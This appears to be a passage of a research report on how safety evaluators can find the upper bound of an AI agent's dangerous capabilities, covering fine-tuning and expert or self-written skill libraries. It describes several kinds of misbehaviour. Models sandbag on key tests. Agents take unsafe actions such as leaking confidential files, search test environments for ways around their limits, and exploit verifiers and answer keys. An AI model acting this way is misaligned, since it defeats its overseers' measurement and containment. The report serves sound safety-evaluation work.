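Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. They count a model as having an ability if it shows that ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could then look up the answers.

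Much of an expert-written library gives the model information it doesn't already have, such as a description of an unpublished weakness in a router. Other lessons, such as "check the time limit before you start a long scan", may only remind the model of something it knows.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to tell new skills from hidden ones. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one demonstration of the hacking exercise, its score rose by 36 points, but supplying the password raised it by only 13. The other 23 points could be new skill or ability that even the unlocked model had not been showing, and the experiment can't separate the two. One demonstration took most models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen. Fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score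 on a set of graduate-level science questions by 10 points, although it had no hidden ability to reveal.

Sometimes developers have removed the knowledge, and fine-tuning then tests how easily somebody could put it back. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) ran this test on protein models whose developers had left hazardous material out of the training data. Filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, it hardly matters whether an attacker's training elicits an ability or teaches it, since the attacker gets the ability either way.

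Whether a prompt teaches the agent something new matters more when the agent learns alone, but such an agent also learns from its own stored skills and memories. The evaluator only has to exclude what the agent could not have learned within its accumulation budget. A prompt can therefore be unreasonable in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense and still belong in a fair test of self-teaching.

A fine-tuning score can't substitute for a score with a library of skills and memories, and either could be higher, because the two methods can teach different things. Fine-tuning over thousands of practice attempts may give a model a fluency that no notes could, while notes may contain a fact that the training data never included.

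### Which model should read the library?

Since text doesn't remove refusals, an evaluator who gives a library to an ordinary commercial model may measure only its willingness to answer, not its ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how large the gap between the two can be. On one hazardous biology task, every version of the model with its full production safeguards refused every request, while a "railfree" version, which OpenAI had prepared without biological safeguards, scored 69.8%. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the railfree score is the relevant one. Safeguards can also be weaker than they look. When SecureBio tested an early version with its external filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on that task, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused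 every request.

A model that doesn't refuse may still sandbag. Redwood Research argues that general training in helpfulness should remove habits that show up across many tasks, such as avoiding anything harmful, but could fail to fix a model that holds back only on the few tests that matter most. Oak behaved roughly that way, and training against refusals didn't help. If an evaluator can't rule out such behaviour on other grounds, the model also needs some training on demonstrations of the tested task or a very similar one.

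The evaluator can then run the test four ways, with and without the training and with and without the library. Suppose that the agent from the earlier example, whose own stores could take it to 40%, sandbags in tests but not in deployment. The scores might look like this:

| Model | Empty store | Expert library |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 20% | 25% |
| After fine-tuning | 32% | 47% |

With these invented numbers, an evaluator who tested only the released model would report a ceiling of 25%, which is 15 points too low. The library appears to add five points in the top row and 15 in the bottom row, because a model that isn't trying gets little out of good instructions. Fine-tuning alone gives 32%, which is also below what the agent could reach, so only fine-tuning combined with the library produces a valid bound. Nobody appears to have published all four measurements for a dangerous capability.

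Fine-tuning the model first can make it less capable. Taylor and colleagues found that training against refusals lowered their models' scores on most tasks, though OpenAI avoided such damage in gpt-oss. If the training made a model worse at following long instructions, a good library would look weak because the model used it poorly. The evaluator can check for this by giving both versions of the model a harmless library, such as skills for processing invoices, and confirming that the fine-tuned version uses it at least as well.

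## How much do expert-written skills help, and when do agents fail to use them?

SkillsBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, provides the most evidence on how much expert-written skills help with ordinary work. Across its 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Agents with the skills available still failed about half the time, and a red team needs to understand why.

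### The SkillsBench experiment

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, chosen from 400 that 142 contributors submitted. A specialist without AI tools would need one to four hours for 53 of them and more than four hours for another 28. Each task comes with data, a folder of skills, and a verifier, which automatically checks whether the agent did the task correctly. Every agent attempts every task three times with the folder and three times without it, for a total of 9,396 runs. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find the right ones itself.

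In one task, the agent receives streamflow measurements from American rivers and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed in 1.9% of runs. The skill specifies the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gives the exact function calls. With the skill, agents passed in 68.5% of runs.

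The ten tasks that improved most gained 67 points on average. Their skills tended to include a working script with sensible default settings, or to name the right data source and its quirks. Some stated the exact file format that the verifier checks. Knowing the format may matter less for a dangerous capability, since an attack doesn't need to produce a correctly formatted file. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark's first version, suggests that part of the gain may have come from better formatting.

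In cybersecurity, the pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4% with skills. SkillsBench has only seven tasks in this field, and Li and colleagues advise treating the figure as descriptive. The security tasks they discuss are mostly defensive. On one, intrusion detection, the skill raised the success rate from 0% to 81.5%. Instructions for carrying out an attack might help more or less. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points) and mathematics the least (9.7). Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that models saw little of in training, so a red team may add little on subjects the model already knows well.

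The average gain also depends on how the benchmark's organisers chose the tasks. They wanted tasks that skills made significantly easier, and rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. They also took skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings. *SkillsBench Review* adds that contributors often wrote a skill for their own task. One skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings came with a script for the same two quarters the task covered. For such reasons, the review suggests that the average gain may be an upper bound on how much skills help in practice.

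Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked the benchmark's source code and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. The average gain was 18.7 points, but it was 74.6 points on three tasks with problems in their grading or definitions. Without those three, the average would be about 17 points if every task counts equally, so they don't explain most of the effect.

Many articles still quote figures from the first version of SkillsBench, which had 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. It reported a gain of 16.2 points from expert-written skills and a loss of 1.3 points from skills the agents wrote themselves. In the current version, the gain from expert-written skills has hardly changed, at 16.6 points, but the loss from self-written skills is much larger.

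### Skills that agents wrote before starting work

For three of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agent wrote for itself. One session, instructed not to solve the task, read it and wrote skills for it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Agent's own skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
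| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did 8 to 11.5 points worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small number of runs with especially large differences and found three causes. The second session often never opened the new skills, and in ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI it did not even list them. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. The third cause was confident mistakes in the skills themselves. One agent wrote that a 3D scan was in millimetres and multiplied accordingly, which made its answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The organisers later changed that task's verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success was also poor evidence for self-written skills, because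 the agent had written down which elements of the web page the verifier would check.

The experts' skills beat the agents' own by 26 to 36 points. This gap is weak evidence about T, the score that an agent could reach with a store it had built through experience, and so about whether a red team could easily write something better. The agents in this experiment wrote their skills before doing any of the work, and the skills contained little beyond the model's prior, meaning what a model writes about a topic unaided. An agent that has been in use for months can also learn from its past failures, and agents that revise their skills over several rounds of practice are a different case. Two of the three causes also come from how the experiment passed the skills from one session to the next.

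### When instructions get in the way

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the expert skills than without them. Li and colleagues compared runs on these tasks and found three patterns:

- The skill prescribed a heavy method where a simpler one would have done, as in a task on adaptive cruise control.
- A general recipe displaced a better approach that the model would have chosen by itself, as in a task on scheduling exams.
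- The skill required a tool that the agent could not debug when it went wrong, as in a task that used the intrusion-detection program Suricata.

In each case, the skill described one correct procedure without saying when to avoid it or what to try if it failed. Human specialists can usually judge both themselves, so experts may not think to write them down.

The count of 13 is less reliable than the patterns. With 18 combinations and three attempts each, every task has 54 runs with skills and 54 without. The largest drop, 7.4 points, is four fewer successes out of 54, and the smallest drops are one fewer. Some of these drops could be due to chance. Zhang and Long also found that four tasks had only placeholder skill folders, and that one harness added 48 built-in skills in most runs. They conclude that the raw negative results cannot show that skills cause harm.

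Other research reports similar failures. According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), a separate software benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, found limited gains, and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project's context. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills can fail when an agent follows them too rigidly or when the task requires rethinking the problem. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that comparing runs with and without a skill can't explain why the skill failed, and that researchers need to compare it with another skill that succeeds on the same task. A red team could write two versions of each important skill to show whether a failure comes from the wording or from the agent.

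An evaluator looking for a maximum may not reach it by installing everything the experts know. In SkillsBench, tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, but the longest, most exhaustive documentation added 0.7. Li and colleagues suggest that extra material gives agents more to process and sometimes contradicts itself.

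However, these figures compare different tasks, and nobody tested the same task with libraries of different sizes. Tasks that need four skills may be harder to help with, and only five tasks had the longest documentation. A red team would have to test the effect of size directly, by cutting down its library and seeing whether the score goes up.

### The same skills in different agents

SkillsBench gave every combination of model and harness the same skill folders, but the gains from them ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows eight of the 18 combinations. OpenHands is an open-source harness that works with many models, while Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respectively. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills.

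| Model and harness | No skills | Expert skills | Gain | Opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 92.0% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 68.2% |
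| Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 46.4% |

Three models ran in two harnesses, and each gained more from skills in its own developer's harness. Opus 4.7 scored about eight points higher with skills in Claude Code than in OpenHands. A difference that large could change the result of a safety test. In the earlier invented example, an eight-point drop would have cut the library's score from 47% to 39%, just below the 40% that the agent could reach alone, so the bound would have failed.

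Part of the difference comes from whether the agent reads the skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in only 54% of its runs in OpenHands. It passed 68.7% of those runs, and the published figures imply that it passed about 34% of the others, roughly what it scored with no skills installed. Some of that gap may arise because agents open skills more often on tasks that suit them. Even so, an evaluator who saw only the overall score of 52.8% might blame the skills for failures in runs where the agent never read them.

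Agents can also fail after reading a skill. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened one in nearly every run and still failed a third of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skills is usually not the main obstacle, though this may depend on the kind of work. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) tracked which skills agents opened in repeated attempts at the same tasks. On one benchmark, agents read the relevant kind of skill in nearly every run, but in investment banking and law they read it in all five attempts on only 28–47% of tasks.

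These 18 combinations are no longer the newest; BenchFlow, the group behind the project, listed 24 on its public leaderboard in June 2026. Newer models may well find and follow skills more reliably, but the SkillsBench results give little reason to assume that better models gain more from them. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, less than its predecessor.

### Choosing among similar skills

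A red team's library for a whole cyberattack would contain many skills that do not apply to the step at hand. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with this, using tasks that they rarely complete without the right skills. It mixed those skills with two distractors that were unrelated to the task and three that looked relevant but did not apply.

| Model | No skills | Correct skills | Correct skills and distractors |
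|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24% | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 72% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% | 66% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10% | 32% | 26% |

Five distractors lowered these models' scores by 2 to 12 points. The gains from the correct skills are much larger than in SkillsBench because Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks where skills made a big difference.

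The weakest model in the table, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead struggled to follow the skills it chose. With only the correct skills installed, it scored 88 out of 100 for choosing the right ones but about 40 for carrying out their key steps. Clearer skill descriptions would not help such an agent much, but a script that performs the steps for it might.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how well agents select skills from much larger libraries, without asking them to do the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices became clearly worse with about 46 distractors, GPT-5.5's with about 56, and Opus 4.7's with about 195. With 50,000 distractors, Opus 4.7 picked none of the correct skills in 40% of cases. Replacing 50 unrelated distractors with 50 close look-alikes lowered GPT-5.5's selection score from 0.84 to 0.59 out of 1. A red team can create the same problem with look-alikes if several experts each write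 an alternative skill for the same step.

Fine-tuning can make a model better at using skills. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on runs in which an agent passed the task and followed the skills properly. Its success rate with distractors rose from 14% to 32%. Training on all successful runs, including those in which the agent succeeded by trial and error, raised it only to 18%. This is another reason to test a library on a fine-tuned model as well as the released one.

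No published result yet shows how much of the benefit of expert skills remains when an agent must find them in a full library and also has its own memories. In *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026), Dong, Wei and colleagues describe an experiment to test this, but they have not yet reported results. They plan to run 11 models in four harnesses under three conditions: no skills, hand-picked skills, and a library the agent must search. They will run each condition with and without memory of the agent's earlier successful runs. This would allow a direct comparison between experts' skills and an agent's own memories, though on only four tasks, from materials science and biology.

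Dong and colleagues call hand-picked skills "an upper bound, not a deployment condition", because a person has already decided which knowledge is relevant. They mean a bound on how much a given set of skills can help in ordinary use, so an agent with a better set could exceed it.

### Missing information and unsafe actions

Agents sometimes fail because they don't know how to operate the software, and a few pages of instructions can then raise their scores a lot. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents on 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. In a harness called OpenClaw, six models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks without help, and many runs ended within three steps. The researchers then added skills that explained each service's commands and a general prompt with ten rules, such as processing every item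 and checking before deleting anything. With both, the models completed 39–63%.

The starting scores were low more because the models lacked information than because they lacked ability. GPT-5.4 completed 1% of the tasks in OpenClaw without help but 30% in Codex, which already describes its tools to the model. For the more capable models tested with each kind of help separately, either the skills or the general prompt was enough to reach about 55–60%, and adding the other helped little. Li, Choe and colleagues had refined both on these same tasks, so the improvement on new tasks could be smaller. A red team that adjusts its library to a practice network runs the same risk of overfitting.

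Skills also made the agents more dangerous. On tasks designed to tempt them into harmful actions, such as sending confidential files to outsiders, agents without help rarely took unsafe actions because they did almost nothing at all. With skills and the general prompt, models in OpenClaw took unsafe actions in 7–23% of runs. Li, Choe and colleagues had the complete data needed to separate the effects of skills and the prompt for only five of their eleven combinations of model and harness. They found that skills raised the rate of unsafe actions and that the prompt counteracted the increase, but its effect varied. In Gemini CLI, the prompt lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate from 48% to 33%, while in OpenClaw the same model's rate was 18% with skills alone and 23% with both.

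One rule in the general prompt told agents to ignore instructions hidden in documents, which is a sensible defence against trickery. It backfired when Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a legal notice not to amend certain contracts yet, treated it as a hidden instruction, and changed all five contracts. A red team that tests its rules one at a time on easy cases could miss this kind of mistake.

All six models also searched the test environment, to some extent, for ways around its limits. An evaluator who gives an agent a library of attack techniques needs a test environment that can contain the agent with that library, because the agent may be much more capable with it than without it.

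### Agents that go beyond the experts' skills

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents use expert skills that are not quite enough. The agents wrote programs to control a simulated robot on five tasks, such as hanging up a tool or plugging in a USB-C connector. Each agent had a general skill library and expert skills for the specific task. It wrote a program, then revised it twice after seeing how the robot had performed.

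Four agents started with success rates of 43–45%. After two revisions, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 48% and 46%. A program written by human experts scored 82%, and Opus 5 came within a point of that at a different effort setting.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues traced where the lines of each first program came from. New code made up 24% of the lines for Opus 5, 18% for the later Opus 5.5 and 12% for Fable 5.1. It made up only 4–7% for the four models that relied most on the supplied skills, including GPT-6 Astra. The models that wrote more new code kept much of the experts' work, but extended it and departed from it where it fell short. The researchers describe expert skills as "a boundary for weaker models but a scaffold for stronger ones". "Stronger" here must mean better at this kind of work, since GPT-6 Astra is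 highly capable in other respects. With so few models, the link between new code and later improvement could have another cause.

Agents outperformed the human experts on one task and did worse on another. On a cable-routing task, the human-written program succeeded 47% of the time, while every agent's first program scored at least 67%. On packing syringes, the human program scored 90% and no agent got above 60%. A red team therefore can't use its experts' performance on a task to estimate how well an agent will do with the team's library.

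These results also suggest that a single test straight after installation can give too low a score. Two rounds of feedback raised Opus 5's score from 45% to 74% with the same expert skills. If the agent will receive feedback in deployment, the evaluator should let it practise with the library and keep what it learns, then test it again.

### What a red team could do that these authors did not

These libraries were written to be useful, and none was meant to find the highest score an agent could reach. The SkillsBench contributors wrote general skills for every agent, whereas a red team can write for one model in one harness and revise the library after watching the model fail. The team can rewrite the description of a skill the agent overlooks or put the skill's full text directly into the context, and it can suggest a simpler tool when the agent gets stuck on a complicated one. A determined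 team might therefore add considerably more than 16.6 points.

Expert-written skills might also help less on dangerous tasks, because SkillsBench selected tasks that skills made easier, and a dangerous task might not be one of those. Breaking into an unfamiliar network, for example, could depend on improvisation that is hard to write down. The average gain on office and science tasks therefore doesn't show whether skills would help more or less on dangerous ones.

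A skill library that suits one model may do little for another, or for the same model in a different harness. Experts cannot reliably predict this from reading the library, so they have to test it with the model and harness that the safety claim covers. Alongside the score, they should publish how often the agent opened each skill and where it stopped following the instructions. If the agent never opened the main attack skill, a low score is no evidence that it would have failed with that knowledge.

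## Can agents write better libraries for themselves than experts write for them?

A red team's library is also not an upper bound if the agent, working alone for long enough, would write a better one. The SkillsBench agents that did worse with their own skills had written them before trying any of the work. Several research teams have since let agents practise first. In some of their experiments the experts' skills still work much better, and in others the agents' own skills do, sometimes on the same tasks.

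### Experiments in which experts stay ahead

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, had six models write skills for 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for vulnerable components. Each model saw the task's instructions and one example of it. A separate agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the skills on 100 versions of the tasks with different data. It passed 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. The models wrote theirs in four ways:

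| Method | How the model wrote its skills | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | In a single pass | 30.4% |
| Self-feedback | Tried the task with a first draft, reviewed the attempt and revised | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | After a failed attempt, put questions to a teacher that could see the experts' skills | 27.5% |
| Skill creator | Followed a structured writing procedure adapted from Anthropic's | 27.3% |

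The best combination of method and model, one-shot writing by Sonnet 4.6, reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between no skills and the experts' skills. Averaged over the six models, the best method closes only about a third of it.

The models' skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the version the model had seen, so they were not too narrow. They lacked something central to the task. A judge model scored them as covering about 40% of the points needed for a solution, against 93% for the experts' skills, though the judge had drawn those points partly from the experts' skills. Almost all of the models' skills contained only text, while about a third of the experts' skills included scripts.

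Zhong and colleagues also ran two of the methods for four rounds, using Sonnet 4.6 on three office tasks. Accuracy with self-feedback rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, while accuracy with a teacher rose steadily through the fourth round. They conclude that outside feedback gives a model something new to learn, while revision without it makes the skills drift. The evidence that a teacher helps is thin, because teacher feedback did worse across the whole benchmark than writing the skills once. The teacher had also read the experts' skills, which makes it closer to an expert tutor than to anything an agent would have when working alone.

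The choice of tasks also favoured the experts. A task was included in the benchmark only if the agent usually failed it without skills and had solved every version of it at least once with the human-written skills. This excluded any task on which the experts' skills were useless.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes skills from its own attempts, runs tests on any scripts it writes, and keeps notes on how each skill performs. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with expert-written ones. On SkillLearnBench, the corresponding scores were 43%, 48% and 72%.

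The SkillsBench average combines two groups of tasks. The agent produced a usable skill for 47 of the 75 tasks, and on those it scored higher with its own skills (85.2%) than with the experts' (81.2%). It had no skill for the other 28, and Lin and colleagues counted each as zero. This rule makes little difference, because the published averages imply that the agent scored almost exactly zero on these tasks without skills. With the experts' skills, it scored about 24% on them. So the agent could write good instructions for tasks it sometimes managed already, but it had no successful attempt to learn from on the rest.

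Safety evaluators usually worry about tasks that the agent cannot yet do, so the 28 tasks are the more relevant group. The result on the 47 also needs some caution, because Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the same task the agent had attempted before writing it. Such a skill can record details of that task that would not help with another.

### How SkillEvolver practises

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, gave an agent a set of instructions for teaching itself a new task. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 83 SkillsBench tasks. For each task the agent had a practice version with the same structure but different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject. It worked through this loop:

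1. The agent writes four plans that differ in some major choice, such as which algorithm to use. Four fresh agents each try one plan on the practice version.
2. An automatic test marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The agent compares the two groups and looks for what the successful attempts did that the others did not.
3. It writes a skill based on that difference and leaves out anything a model would probably know already.
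4. A separate session, which has not seen the first agent's reasoning, audits the skill. It looks for answers copied from the practice version, for example, and for scripts that agents never run. If it finds a fault, the agent has to fix it.
5. Four fresh agents then try the practice version with the skill installed, following new plans aimed at its weak points. The agent corrects whatever misled them, and the audit runs again.

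The agent then chooses a final version of the skill, and five fresh agents use it on the real task. The whole process costs about $4 per task.

| Skills installed | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Written by the agent in one go | 32.0% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator procedure | 33.9% |
| Written by experts | 43.6% |
| SkillEvolver, first round only | 48.2% |
| SkillEvolver, both rounds | 56.8% |

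After eight practice attempts, the agent scored 13 points higher with its own library than with the experts' skills. Its own library did better on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and did worse on 21. With it, the agent also scored 40% on the 23 tasks it had never passed alone or with the experts' skills. That figure may be somewhat high, since the paper's averages for each category of task add up to more than its overall score.

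One improvement came from fixing the kind of problem that left experts' skills unread in SkillsBench. For a task on planning household actions, the first version of the skill had correct instructions, but its description did not prompt the agents to open it, and every attempt failed. The second version changed only the description, and all five agents then opened the skill and passed.

Practice could also teach the wrong lesson. The practice version of the court-form task was a medical intake form, and the agent learned from it to leave a box empty unless the instructions mentioned it. But some boxes on the court form needed a "no" by default. Agents passed this task in all four attempts without a skill but failed all five with the skill, and the second round of practice only reinforced the mistake.

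### How much of this did the agent do by itself?

The paper mentions an optional "small hand merge" of skill versions before the final test. This probably means that the agent combined two versions, not that people edited the skills, because the paper's description of the procedure assigns this step to the agent. However, people did design the loop, and at least two of the audit's nine checks came from failures the researchers had seen on these same benchmark tasks.

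If the practice attempts left something unclear, the agent could also read the practice version's test code, and after that its reference solution. An agent learning to attack a real network would have neither, though it might have both for a published practice exercise.

Reading the answers cannot account for the whole result. The skill-creator procedure in the table had the same practice version and could read its tests and solution in full, but it scored only 33.9%. Its drafts were graded by other copies of the model and never went through the automatic test. SkillEvolver's biggest advantage seems to be that fresh agents used each draft and a reliable test checked whether they had succeeded.

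### Two more systems that overtook the experts

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one session to write the skill and a second to write tests for the results. The second session sees the task and the output but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. When the output fails these tests, the second session explains what went wrong and the first revises the skill. When the output passes, the benchmark's real test runs the skill in a fresh environment and returns only pass or fail. If the skill fails, the second session has to write harder tests.

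On 85 SkillsBench tasks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 30.6% without skills, 53.5% with skills written by experts and 71.1% with skills it wrote itself. Its first drafts were no better than having no skills. During practice, the pass rate reached 44% in the second round, 63% in the third, which was higher than with the experts' skills, and 75% in the fifth.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues mention no separate practice version in their main description of the method, so the agent seems to have practised on the same tasks they later scored. It could submit a skill to the real test up to five times, and it kept the best one. Such a score overstates how well the agent would do on a new task of the same kind. It may be a fair estimate for an agent that can keep returning to one target, because that agent would also be practising on the system it wants to break into. The researchers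 also supplied general background documents without solution procedures.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) makes the procedure for improving skills a skill too, so that the agent can use the procedure to improve the procedure itself. The paper tests this on SkillEvolver's 83 tasks and practice versions, with GPT-6 Luna in Codex.

| Skills installed | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
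| None | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, using the original procedure | 55.9% |
| Written by experts | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, using the improved procedure | 60.7% |

The agent's lead over the experts is only 4.3 points here, and all of it depends on the agent's improvements to its own procedure. The original procedure often accepted a revised skill that scored no better than the previous one. One improvement was a rule that allowed this only if the record of the attempt showed progress on the failure the agent was trying to fix. Skill∞ also led the experts by 5.3 points with an older model and by 3.6 points in a different harness.

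SkillEvolver, by contrast, lost its lead when Tao and colleagues reran it with the newer model. It scored two points below the experts instead of 13 above. An evaluator therefore can't add the undershoot measured on one model to the experts' score on another.

More revisions made the skills much better. On a set of tasks that Tao and colleagues chose because practice had helped on them, the pass rate was 12.5% without skills, 47.5% after one attempt at a better skill and 82.5% after up to eight attempts. The choice of tasks inflates these numbers, but they suggest that an agent's library may keep improving for as long as its budget lasts.

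Skills that one agent writes can also help others. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave six other models the skills that Opus 4.6 had written, the models' pass rates rose by 35 to 44 percentage points, with Claude Haiku 4.5 going from 10.4% to 54.5%. Lin and colleagues gave skills written by MUSE-Autoskill to another agent, Hermes, which scored 51.9% with them and 48.0% with the experts' skills. If agents in a deployment can share files, an evaluator has to consider what skills the strongest agent could write for the weaker ones.

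The results on cybersecurity tasks conflict. In CoEvoSkills, the agent's skills scored 23 points higher than the experts'. In the main Skill∞ experiment, the experts' skills scored 68.6%, while the agent's own scored 51.4%, the same as no skills. In the different harness, the agent's skills scored three points higher than the experts'. The Skill∞ figures come from seven tasks, too few to show whether agents or experts write better security skills.

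### Why the two groups of results differ

The experiments gave agents very different opportunities to learn.

| Experiment | Test results the agent saw during practice | What it practised on | Own skills | Experts' skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLearnBench, self-feedback | None | One example of the task | 31.1% | 74.5% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | Mainly its own tests and errors | The task itself | 53.4% | 59.7% |
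| SkillEvolver | Pass or fail after every attempt | A practice version | 56.8% | 43.6% |
| CoEvoSkills | Pass or fail, up to five times | Apparently the task itself | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Skill∞ | Detailed results | A practice version | 60.7% | 56.4% |

In the last three experiments, the agents did better than the experts. These agents could use a reliable test to find out whether a skill worked, then revise it and try again. Their systems also used separate sessions to write and check the skills, so that the author did not simply approve its own work. The experts did better where an agent had to rely mainly on its own judgement. The tasks, models and harnesses also differed, so the table can't show how much each advantage contributed.

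The answer key may have helped the agent a lot in Skill∞. In one published example, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene. The agent's first skill failed every time because it assigned some pieces to the wrong part. The agent then found the correct rule in the human-written reference program that came with the practice version of the task, and wrote a script that followed it. After that, all five attempts at the real task passed.

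The experts were also at a disadvantage, because none of these teams let them revise their skills using the practice attempts and test results that the agents had. Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest that experts' skills fall short because people and models work differently, so a procedure that feels natural to a specialist may not suit a model. That could be true, but their experiment compares agents that had feedback with experts who had none. A red team with the same feedback might well write better skills than the agents.

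Neither set of skills contained everything useful. On tasks that agents solved fairly often with the experts' skills but never without skills, Tao and colleagues found that agents scored 58.5% with the experts' skills and 29.2% with Skill∞. On the 19 tasks that agents never solved with the experts' skills, they scored 30.5% with Skill∞. Sorting tasks by how agents did with the experts' skills exaggerates both differences, since some of those results were luck. Even so, an agent that started with the experts' library and then practised might do better than either score suggests.

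### Do the gains last when the tasks keep changing?

The agents in these experiments prepared for one task at a time. An agent in daily use handles one task after another, and what it learns from one may not help with the next.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has five such streams of 100 tasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks are ordered from easy to hard so that earlier ones might help with later ones. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can add to its skills or change them. Across three models and the five fields, working through the stream in order raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with starting every task afresh.

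That is a much smaller gain than SkillEvolver's, and the skills may not have caused it. In a second experiment, two models worked through three of the streams while keeping their earlier conversations and feedback but no skill library. They averaged 0.585, compared with 0.582 with a library and 0.469 when they started afresh each time. On short-answer healthcare questions, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86% whether or not it kept a library. Some of this improvement could come from learning what form of answer the grader accepts.

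The library tended to help on tasks where the answer had to match exactly or a program checked the result, and to hurt on open-ended questions. Guan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. A folder of skills may be the wrong thing for a red team to imitate, because an agent's raw records of earlier tasks and the feedback on them can be just as useful.

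Gains were larger when the tasks in a stream resembled each other. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family follow a similar workflow and get harder, and the agent attempts each one once. KEEL then matches the result of each check to what the agent did. It turns successes into skills and failures into lessons, and it withdraws advice that later evidence contradicts.

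| Model | Nothing saved | KEEL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 65.7% | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0% | 61.4% | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 65.7% | +6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 44.0% | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 28.9% | −8.4 |

The advantage appeared from the second task in a family onwards, so even one earlier attempt helped. With Opus 4.6, lessons alone reached 63.9% and skills alone 59.0%, which suggests that records of failure were more useful than records of success. Haiku 4.5 got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may misread both the evidence it bases its advice on and the advice itself when using it. A store that harms a weaker model could therefore become helpful after a model upgrade.

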